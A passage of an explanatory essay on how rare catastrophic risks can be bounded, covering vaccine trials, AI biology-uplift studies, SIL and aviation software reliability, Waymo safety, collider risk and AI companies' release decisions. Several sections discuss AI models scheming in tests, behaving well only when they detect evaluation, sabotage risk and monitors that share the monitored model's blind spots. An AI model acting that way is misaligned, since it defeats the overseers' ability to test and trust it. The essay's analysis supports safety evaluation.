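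The trial had to show that the upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio was no higher than ten. Within six weeks of a dose, six vaccinated infants and five unvaccinated infants had the complication. After adjustment for the trial's design, the risk ratio was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4, so the vaccine passed. With only 11 cases, even a trial this large could not exclude a doubling of the risk. Under the formula above, excluding a doubling requires 88 cases, which would have taken about 540,000 infants.

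The trial could not exclude an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 either, because that would have meant only three or four more cases among the 34,000 vaccinated infants. Doctors were also reassured that, unlike with the earlier vaccine, the cases did not cluster in the days after a dose. Monitoring after approval found a small risk, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. The exclusion test had ruled out only a very large increase in risk. Regulators kept the vaccine because it prevents far more serious illness than it causes.

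### Language models in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with hands-on biology. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the 153 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

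For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The main measure was how many completed the three central tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The best estimate of the uplift, the ratio of the first rate to the second, was 0.79. This means that people with models did slightly worse, but the 95% interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62.

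The trial found that language models made no significant difference, but its results don't rule out that they more than doubled the success rate. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small, because they had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the language-model group to succeed. At the actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

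Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian model. The best estimate was a 1.42-fold uplift for a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, there is about a 13% chance that the uplift is more than twofold. The pooled result passes a best-estimate test with a limit of two but fails an exclusion test with the same limit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be.

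The group with models also did better on other measures. They got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. They were not much better at choosing the right materials, partly because the models often gave them wrong information. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

How many participants would it take to exclude a doubling? When an outcome has two possible results and models make no difference, the number needed in each group is:

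n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln M)²

Here p is the success rate without a model. With p at 6.6% and M at 2, each group needs about 620 people, so the trial would need about 1,240 in total, eight times as many as it had. If models truly raised the success rate by 42%, excluding a doubling would take about 4,300 people. Even with the success rate the researchers had expected, excluding a doubling would have taken about 380.

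Tasks that more people can complete need smaller trials, but they may also be less informative. More than half of the internet group grew cells, so no model could have doubled their success rate. A company could easily exclude a doubling by choosing tasks that most people can do without a model. A rule for uplift trials would have to specify how hard the tasks should be as well as the ratio to exclude.

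### Larger effects on paper

Uplift looks much greater when participants answer questions or write plans instead of working in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. With a 5% baseline, that interval means a correct answer became 2.4 to 5.3 times as likely. But novices with and without access did about equally well on long written answers about virology.

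Anthropic ran a smaller trial before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days planning how someone might acquire a biological weapon. According to the company's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, people with only the internet scored 25% on average and those with the model scored 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Each average had a margin of 13 points. The upper end of the interval for the ratio is about 4.4 if those are 95% margins and about 7.5 if they are standard errors.

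The table compares these results. The last column assumes a 90% chance of success. Where it gives a number, it also assumes that models actually provide no uplift.

| Study and outcome | Best estimate | Upper end of 95% interval | Participants needed to exclude a doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues, three central tasks | 0.79 | 2.62 | About 1,240 |
| Hong and colleagues, typical task | 1.42 | 2.62 | At least 350 |
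| Hong and colleagues, growing cells | 1.25 | About 1.6 | Already excluded |
| *LLM Novice Uplift*, computer-based problems | About 3.6 | About 5.3 | Impossible if the estimate is right |
| Anthropic, written plans | About 2.5 | 4.4 or 7.5 | Impossible if the estimate is right |

The figure of 350 is a minimum because part of the uncertainty about a typical task comes from testing only five tasks, and adding people would not reduce that part.

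In these studies, the conclusion depends more on which outcome is measured than on whether one uses the best estimate or the upper bound. On computer-based problems, models more than doubled novices' success by either measure. In the laboratory, the best estimate is less than a doubling, but the upper bound is more than one. Laboratory work is closer to the harm people worry about, so it should carry more weight, but the evidence there is also the weakest. Hong and colleagues report that other public studies of hands-on work are rare, and that most were short or had ten participants or fewer. If all ten people in such a study fail with a model's help, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

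### Models change before the results arrive

A drug's molecule stays the same, so a four-year trial can inform prescriptions for decades. The AI models in the laboratory trial changed while it was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The trial began in June 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the AI companies had released newer models.

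Larger trials make this problem worse. If the same laboratory took 153 people at a time, testing 1,240 people would take about 65 weeks. Using several laboratories in parallel would shorten the delay, but participants would still spend roughly 190,000 hours in total. A developer facing an exclusion test would have to choose between a quick trial that excludes little and a slow one that ends when few people still use the model.

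An upper bound for an old model can be extended to a new one only with evidence about the difference between them. Suppose the old model's uplift is at most 2.62 and researchers can rule out the new one helping more than 1.5 times as much. The new model's uplift is then at most about 3.9. Multiplying two upper bounds overstates the risk somewhat, as it did for cancer, but leaving out the second would mean assuming that the new model helps no more than the old one.

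A company can run benchmarks in hours to measure the difference, but nobody will know how a higher score affects uplift until researchers have run several laboratory trials with models of different abilities. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on biology benchmarks, but those models did not help many more novices succeed. Later users may also get more help from the same model as people become more skilled at using it. Participants in the trial had only four hours of training in using language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to analyse.

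Companies could gain time by testing their strongest unreleased models. If a trial excluded a large uplift from a strong model, the result would probably also cover weaker models that work in a similar way. But the company would have to delay the strong model's release until the trial finished, and the result would still provide little evidence about its successor.

### A harm that nobody can test directly

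Researchers can count heart attacks in a diabetes drug trial, but they cannot ask participants in an AI uplift trial to build a weapon. Hong and colleagues used safe substitutes and left out some of the work a real project would involve, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. They caution that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier AI.

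The QT interval is also a substitute for the real harm. It is useful because doctors had already seen drugs that lengthened it and caused fatal heart rhythms, so regulators could estimate how large an effect was dangerous. Nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted attacks, so a limit of two is only a convenient round number and isn't equivalent to the 10-millisecond limit for drugs.

In a real project, as in the earlier example of a four-step attack, small gains at each step would multiply. An uplift of 42% at each of five independent steps would raise the chance of completing all five almost sixfold. The three central tasks partly test this, since participants had to complete all of them, but only nine people did. Multiplying could also overstate the combined gain, because a single step that models do not help with could stop almost everyone.

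The average may hide a large effect on a few people. If 3.8% of people could gain a great deal from a model, a random group of 77 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. Attackers might also be more determined or more skilled than a typical undergraduate, and they could use a model for much longer than eight weeks. Recruiting people who resemble plausible attackers would therefore help more than recruiting more undergraduates. The FDA did something similar when it asked diabetes companies to include patients at high risk of heart disease.

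Uplift trials could also adopt the positive control by adding a third group that works with an experienced human tutor, whose help should make a clear difference. If the tutored group did no better than the internet group, the exercise would be too hard or too short to detect any useful help, and a poor result for language models would not be reassuring. If the tutored group did much better than the internet group and the group with models did not, the result would be far more convincing evidence that the models gave little help.

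Testing very low limits would still be impractical. Suppose the chance of a biological attack is 0.1% a year, it rises in proportion to novices' success rate, and a regulator allows an increase of 0.01 percentage points, as in the example from Koessler and colleagues. The trial would then have to exclude an uplift of 1.1. If 6.6% of novices succeed without models, that would take about 66,000 participants, almost as many as in the rotavirus trial, and each would have to work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

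## Industrial safety: whether very small failure probabilities can be shown

An uplift trial with 66,000 participants would be impractical, yet engineers routinely claim failure rates that would take far more evidence to confirm. Some industrial safety systems must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours, and nobody has tested one for that long. Engineers instead calculate the rate from what they know about the parts and support it with evidence about how they designed the system.

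The international standard IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Its four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) are bands of permitted failure probability. Engineers choose a level by comparing the risk without the safety system to the risk they can tolerate. If a tank would burst once every 100 years without protection, and the limit is once every 50,000 years, the system may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, which calls for SIL 2.

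| Level | Chance of failure each time the system is needed | Dangerous failures per hour of continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

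For comparison, HSE assumes that a human operator typically fails to respond correctly 1 time in 10, or 1 in 100 at best.

For hardware, certifiers accept failure records for the parts, combined with regular tests and redundancy. Suppose a shut-off valve develops a hidden fault about once in 100 years, and staff check it once a year. A fault lasts six months on average before they find it, so the valve is out of action about 0.5% of the time, which is SIL 2. With two valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow, both are out of action about 0.003% of the time if their faults are independent, which is SIL 4. But if a tenth of the faults affect both valves at once, perhaps because the same technician fitted both wrongly, that rises to about 0.05%, which is only SIL 3.

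Software doesn't wear out. A programming error is there from the start and in every copy, so running a second copy gives no protection against it. IEC 61508 sets no numerical failure limit for software, as Ladkin (2015) notes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. It recommends methods for writing and checking the software, which become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels (SILs). The reasoning is that careful work leaves fewer errors, but there is little hard evidence of how many fewer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that users of the standard still could not agree on what following these methods shows about a system's reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard also highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software,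 while acknowledging that such high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

### One failure in a billion flight-hours

Aviation has the best-known target of this kind. Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane, should have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight-hour.

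British regulators derived the target for Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight-hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave a limit of one per 10 million flight-hours for all system failures together. Checking that total was impractical, so they assumed that a plane had no more than 100 possible types of catastrophic failure and divided the limit equally among them. The resulting target of one per billion flight-hours applies to each type of failure, not to the plane as a whole.

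The FAA's numerical test is closer to a best-estimate test than an exclusion test. Manufacturers calculate an average probability, with no confidence level, and a result up to three times the target can still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. The caution comes from other rules. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer thinks that failure is. If experience shows that a failure can happen, a favourable calculation isn't enough. When nobody can validate an assumption that the result depends on, the FAA wants a more cautious analysis or design, or a demonstration that the conclusion holds under a different assumption.

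Under these rules, when a system is too complex to test exhaustively, the FAA also accepts evidence of a disciplined development process, and it requires more discipline where an error could do more harm. Such evidence does not show that the system meets the target failure probability. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, a senior official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, conceding that his agency could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software, although it had certified the aircraft.

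### Why testing alone falls short

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails on average no more than once per 100 million hours takes about 300 million hours of testing without a failure, which is about 34,000 years. That result would only just qualify the system for SIL 4. Showing that it meets the aviation target would take ten times as long. Testing 1,000 copies at once would cut the 34,000 years to 34, but the manufacturer would probably have replaced the design by then.

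Butler and Finelli looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers would have to wait an average of 1.14 million years to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

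One possible shortcut is to fix each error as it appears and extrapolate from the lengthening gaps between failures. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from a program whose testers had removed six errors. The trend implied that the testers would have to remove 23 to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Debugging slows down because the errors that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

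Another idea is to have three separate teams each write a version of a program, then use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about 3 times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% per hour. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more cases of several versions failing on the same input than independence would predict. Different programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are hard for all of them.

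A test to show that versions fail independently would have to be as long as the test it was meant to replace. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million. Engineers could run the system for 100 years and probably never see a joint failure. If they then assumed independence, they would understate the failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

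Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics. For someone with no other evidence, a program that has run for t hours without failing has only a 50% chance of doing so for another t hours. Evidence about the development method adds little unless there are many past projects. If all n earlier systems met the target, and the assessor started from a uniform prior, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the next system still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing the target, and nobody can be sure that the first ten met it, because confirming each one would take thousands of years of testing.

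Some systems are much easier to test. A nuclear shutdown system responds to an emergency and then returns to the same starting state, so engineers can simulate one emergency after another. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence takes about 30,000 runs without a failure, or three weeks at one run a minute. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers should measure software reliability where they can, because a company that only follows the standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk.

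Under British nuclear guidelines in 1993, nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than 1 time in 10,000. A plant that needed a lower risk had to add separate protection. Littlewood and Strigini favoured designing the rest of the system this way, so that safety never depended on a failure probability that nobody could check. But requirements have since become stricter, and by 2011 the protection system of a proposed British reactor needed a failure probability of one in a billion per demand. Two software systems at the old limit would together reach only one in 100 million, even if they failed independently.

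Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their argument that year and thought it still held, although faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible. More simulation reduces statistical uncertainty, but doubts remain about whether the simulator is realistic and whether the checks would detect a failure. They also denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system, the budget and the confidence required.

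### Combining design evidence with experience

A Bayesian assessor can make up for a short test with a strong prior, but a couple of sensible judgements can imply absurd beliefs about the values in between, as in Winkler and colleagues' contrast agent example. *Conservative Bayesian inference* avoids this by having assessors state only the beliefs they can defend and assuming the worst about everything else.

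Suppose that the design evidence gives assessors a probability θ that a system has no dangerous faults at all. They have no view on how often it fails if it does have one. The limit is b failures per hour, and the system has run for t hours without failing. The worst remaining possibility is a failure rate just above the limit, because a system with a higher rate would probably have failed already. The assessors' confidence that the rate is within the limit is then at least:

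θ / (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−bt))

The table shows how long a system must run without failure to give 95% confidence that its failure rate is no more than one per 100 million hours.

| Initial probability of no dangerous faults | Failure-free hours needed | Years for one system |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 514 million | 59,000 |
| 50% | 294 million | 34,000 |
| 90% | 75 million | 8,500 |
| 94% | 19 million | 2,200 |

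Good design evidence can cut the testing to a quarter or less, which helps for a product with thousands of copies in use. But 8,500 years of testing is still too long for a single system, and at an initial probability of 95% the assessors would need no testing at all. The conclusion then depends mostly on the argument for θ. Littlewood and Strigini think good development practice is better evidence that a program is free of faults than that it has any particular failure rate. Collecting that evidence would mean recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, which they said nobody was doing.

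The method is more useful for bounding the mean failure probability. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. If assessors are 95% confident that a shutdown system fails less than 1 time in 10,000, but know nothing about its failure rate if they are wrong, the worst case is that it then always fails. The mean failure probability could therefore be as high as 5%, which is 500 times the bound they were confident about. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the worst possible mean falls to about 1.2 in 10,000, because a system that always fails would have failed during them. A modest number of failure-free trials can thus rule out the gross errors that dominate the mean, even when there are far too few to confirm the original claim.

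### Driverless cars and the value of exposure

Driverless cars once seemed to face the same obstacle as flight software. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. The US then had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. Ruling out a higher rate at 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

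Waymo's cars have now driven about that far. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports on the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. But at least two people have died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo, both in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. In Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and was then hit by another car.

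| Deaths in 270 million miles | Observed rate per 100 million miles | 95% upper bound | Miles needed to rule out 1.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.11 | 275 million |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.33 | 578 million |
| 3 | 1.11 | 2.87 | 711 million |

With two deaths, Waymo passes a best-estimate test against the 2016 benchmark but fails an exclusion test. A third death would push the observed rate above the benchmark, so Waymo would fail the best-estimate test as well.

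The two deaths should be counted even though other drivers appear to have caused them, unless the human figure leaves out similar deaths. The comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo because a death in a two-car crash counts once in the national rate, but would count against both drivers if each had a record like Waymo's. But the comparison also favors Waymo in one way, because its cars drive mostly in cities, where lower speeds make crashes less deadly than on the country roads that the national rate includes.

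The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A reduction that large probably means the cars also prevent deaths, but that inference depends on injury crashes and fatal crashes having similar causes. A car that avoided almost all minor collisions could still have a rare fault that made it accelerate into a crowd.

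Even this much driving could not confirm a small improvement. According to Kalra and Paddock, it would take about 11 billion miles to demonstrate that driverless cars cause 20% fewer deaths than human drivers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference so that a developer can count evidence from design and simulation as well as road miles. Waymo has changed its software and expanded to new cities many times, so adding all its miles together assumes that these changes made the cars no more dangerous.

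Waymo could collect this evidence by starting with a few cars and adding more as its record improved, but that approach isn't available for a catastrophe that would kill everyone.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When operating experience is too short, people have to rely on an argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* that such an argument may itself be mistaken, and that this possibility can matter more than the risk it calculates. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then:

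P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have made a serious mistake, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The possibility of a mistake adds one in a million to the overall risk, making it about 1,000 times the calculated figure. Refining the calculation to one in a trillion would barely change the overall risk. A second argument that reaches the same conclusion by a different route would help far more, provided the two don't share a mistake.

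The mistake can be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, for example, the bomb's designers thought one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion. It did, and the yield was about two and a half times what they had predicted.

In a more recent case from aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on false readings from a sensor. Boeing had not classed this malfunction as catastrophic because it assumed that pilots would recognise and correct it within seconds. The calculated failure rates were of little use because that assumption was wrong. Congress later told the FAA to make manufacturers document such failures and pilots' response times more clearly.

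Some tiny risk estimates can still be useful under this formula. If the safety argument for a new toaster contains a mistake, the chance that the toaster destroys the world is still practically zero. The result depends on P(X | not A), the probability of the disaster if the argument is wrong. This is often the hardest number to estimate, because it describes a situation that the experts have misunderstood. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini suggested handling this cautiously for software by assuming that the system fails whenever one of the main assumptions is false.

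A 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake barely affects an exclusion test at 95% confidence, because the test leaves out the worst 5% of cases. But in the engineers' example, it raises the mean failure probability from a tenth of Russell's limit of one in 100 million to about 100 times that limit.

### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists had to apply these ideas to the risk of extinction in 1999, before Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York switched on a collider that smashes heavy atoms together. Some people feared the collider might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that could convert all the matter it touched into more of itself.

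The laboratory commissioned *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* from Robert Jaffe, Wit Busza and colleagues, who argued on theoretical grounds that a dangerous strangelet was almost impossible. They also noted that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz considered strangelets that would form in space, fall into stars and make them explode. They used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the collider's risk.

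The physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004) that this bound was not reassuring. With 6 billion people alive, it allowed for up to 120 expected deaths, and the most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review allowed for 60,000. Few people would approve a physics experiment expected to kill 120 people. Kent argued that a risk limit consistent with radiation rules would be about one in a million billion per year, even without counting future generations.

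Kent objected that people had calculated a bound on the collider's risk first and then declared it small enough, though he did not claim that the collider was dangerous. An exclusion test requires the limit to be set beforehand, and the astronomical evidence could not show that the risk was below a sensible limit. The case for going ahead depended on the theory, and so on how likely the theory was to be wrong.

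CERN, the European physics laboratory, faced the same question before it opened the Large Hadron Collider in 2008. Its safety review calculated that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 of the collider's experimental programmes. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the chance of disaster from one more. Including collisions on other stars and planets makes the bound far lower, but only if the natural collisions are similar enough to the artificial ones. A black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, while one made in a collider might be slow enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano addressed this difference by studying white dwarfs and neutron stars, which have survived cosmic ray collisions even though they are dense enough to stop fast black holes.

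In 2005, Tegmark and Bostrom addressed the problem that people can only observe a history in which they survived. If catastrophes that destroy planets were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. They used the Earth's fairly late formation to calculate, at 99.9% confidence, that such catastrophes strike a planet less than once in a billion years.

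### Rare behaviour in AI models

An AI developer has an advantage over an aircraft manufacturer because a model can answer thousands of test prompts at once. Ruling out a dangerous answer rate above one in a billion at 95% confidence would take 3 billion clean answers, which would be expensive but wouldn't take thousands of years. The developer may need a rate that low, because even then a service with a billion requests a day would produce about one dangerous answer a day. With only 10,000 clean answers, the developer couldn't rule out nearly 300,000 a day at the same confidence.

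Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate rare behaviour from far fewer prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model chooses its words partly at random, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer today might get a dangerous one once in a million tries. The researchers estimate that probability for each test prompt and look at how the highest values grow as they add prompts. In a simplified example, the highest probability might be one in a billion among 100 prompts and one in 100 million among 1,000. If it keeps rising tenfold with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of a million prompts would get a dangerous answer 1 time in 100,000. The researchers could forecast behaviour, including help with making dangerous chemicals, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested.

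In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) compared several methods on models small enough that they could check the answers by brute force. The most accurate methods searched for inputs likely to produce the rare output, then corrected for the search. If the search makes such inputs 1,000 times as common as in normal use, each one counts for a thousandth as much. These methods, and others that extrapolated from a model's internal activity, did better than running the model on random inputs.

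These are best estimates, and turning them into upper bounds requires an assumption about rare cases that nobody has observed. Butler and Finelli's objection to extrapolating from debugging applies here too. Researchers can confirm a trend only where failures are common enough to count, so they can't show that it continues where failures are rarer.

The test prompts also have to resemble real use. Ladkin describes a company with 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system, more than three times what SIL 3 requires. Those hours count only if future inputs follow the same pattern as past ones, and Ladkin doubts that anyone could show this, because the sequence of inputs from start-up to shutdown almost never repeats. Some software has a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the recorded hours but occasionally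 occurs in a new setting, the software will fail there despite its failure-free record.

Conversations with an AI model vary even more, and users invent new kinds of request after the tests are over. Suppose a developer's test prompts cover 99.9% of real use and the model never fails on them. If it gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 100 of the remaining requests, its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, and testing more prompts of the original kind would never reveal those failures. Attackers make this worse because they look for requests the developer missed. Failures may also go unnoticed, since a plausible but dangerous answer is harder to spot than a crashed computer.

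Feakins and colleagues see the capability levels in AI companies' frameworks as a possible counterpart to SILs. They think industry standards for each hazard would make companies' claims clearer, despite long-standing doubts about SILs themselves. The two fields are far apart, however. Their paper cites a training method that reduced a model's rate of scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. A safety system that reduces a risk tenfold only just qualifies for SIL 1, and engineers would want evidence that the reduction also holds outside the tests.

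Developers could follow the old nuclear guidelines by adding separate monitors and limits on what the model can do, so that safety doesn't rely on the model alone. But a monitor built from a similar model may miss the same dangerous requests, just as programs written by different teams fail on the same difficult inputs.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it would in real use. Ordinary software can't do this unless someone designs it to. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model behaves well only in tests. The model would pass whether or not they are right, so even a billion clean tests could not reduce that 10%, and the assessors could not reach the 95% confidence that an exclusion test requires. They would need other evidence, such as tests that the model can't distinguish from real use, or a reliable way to examine its internal workings.

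## What AI companies did when they could not rule a danger out

Since 2025, AI companies have repeatedly had to make release decisions when nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a capability threshold. The outcome depended on what their rules required when tests were inconclusive.

### Stronger safeguards without a finding of danger

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Under ASL-2, the baseline, Anthropic trained its models to refuse dangerous requests and defended them against opportunistic theft. Under ASL-3, it also had to guard against sophisticated attackers without government backing. A model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make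 biological or chemical weapons.

Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do that. But its policy also required the higher level of safeguards unless the company had established that a model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The developer therefore had to rule the danger out, and inconclusive evidence led to the same safeguards as proof of danger. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, had passed this test.

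The choice of test mattered in Anthropic's uplift trial. The system card for Claude Opus 4 treated an uplift of up to 2.8 as an acceptable risk and an uplift of five or more as a significant one. The trial's best estimate, about 2.5, was within the acceptable range, but the upper end of its interval was at least 4.4, well above that range. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

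Anthropic still released the model after it failed the test, but added safeguards. It used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch conversations and block a narrow range of weapons-related content, and paid outsiders to find ways around them. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's servers, so that a thief would need a long time to copy the model. The classifiers needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless requests. These drawbacks are limited enough that a company can use the safeguards even when it is unsure whether the model is dangerous. Anthropic also kept the option of removing the safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold, which gave it a reason to keep testing.

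The safeguards had a gap, however. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not cover 133 million chats by contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed this only in August 2026. The added risk was probably small, because contractors are a much smaller group than the public. But the case for releasing the model rested on its safeguards, and the classifiers were one of the main ones.

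Two competitors made similar decisions within three months. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks on a computer, and treated its biological and chemical capability as "High". OpenAI defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It acknowledged in the agent's system card that it had no definitive evidence of this ability, but it turned on the corresponding safeguards as a precaution. In August, Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. The company sets this level below the capability threshold to leave time for investigation. It added safeguards before it knew whether the model had crossed the threshold.

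AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pattern across the industry. Several developers could not rule out that their models would help novices develop biological weapons, and released them with heightened safeguards. The exclusion test therefore changed the conditions of release, but it did not cover the risk that remained with the safeguards in place. None of the three companies had set a numerical limit for that remaining risk.

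### An AI-research threshold that became harder to rule out

Anthropic had another threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If a model crossed it, the company had to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing risks from a model that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and explaining how the company had reduced those risks.

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. The model had reached the top of the scale on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests. A top score on a test that is easier than the job cannot show whether the model could do the job, so the tests no longer put an upper limit on its ability.

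Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 anyway, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. It had tried the format four months earlier in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the risk from the previous summer's models was very low but "not fully negligible". The Claude Opus 4.6 report rated the risk in almost the same words. As with Claude Opus 4, the company did much of what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, without finding that it had.

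Outsiders disagreed about how much the remaining evidence was worth. On the forum LessWrong, a user named wunan quoted a critic who complained that one of Anthropic's system cards offered "very little evidence ruling out" an imminent and dramatic acceleration of AI research. The median report from staff who used the model heavily was that it doubled their output. wunan did not believe the figure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The critic and wunan can both be right, because if the staff reports are too unreliable to show an acceleration, they can't rule one out either.

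### The zone of ambiguity

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which tests do not strongly support the claim that a risk is low or the claim that it is high. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. But passing those tests did not show that the models were dangerous, and a long laboratory trial had been inconclusive.

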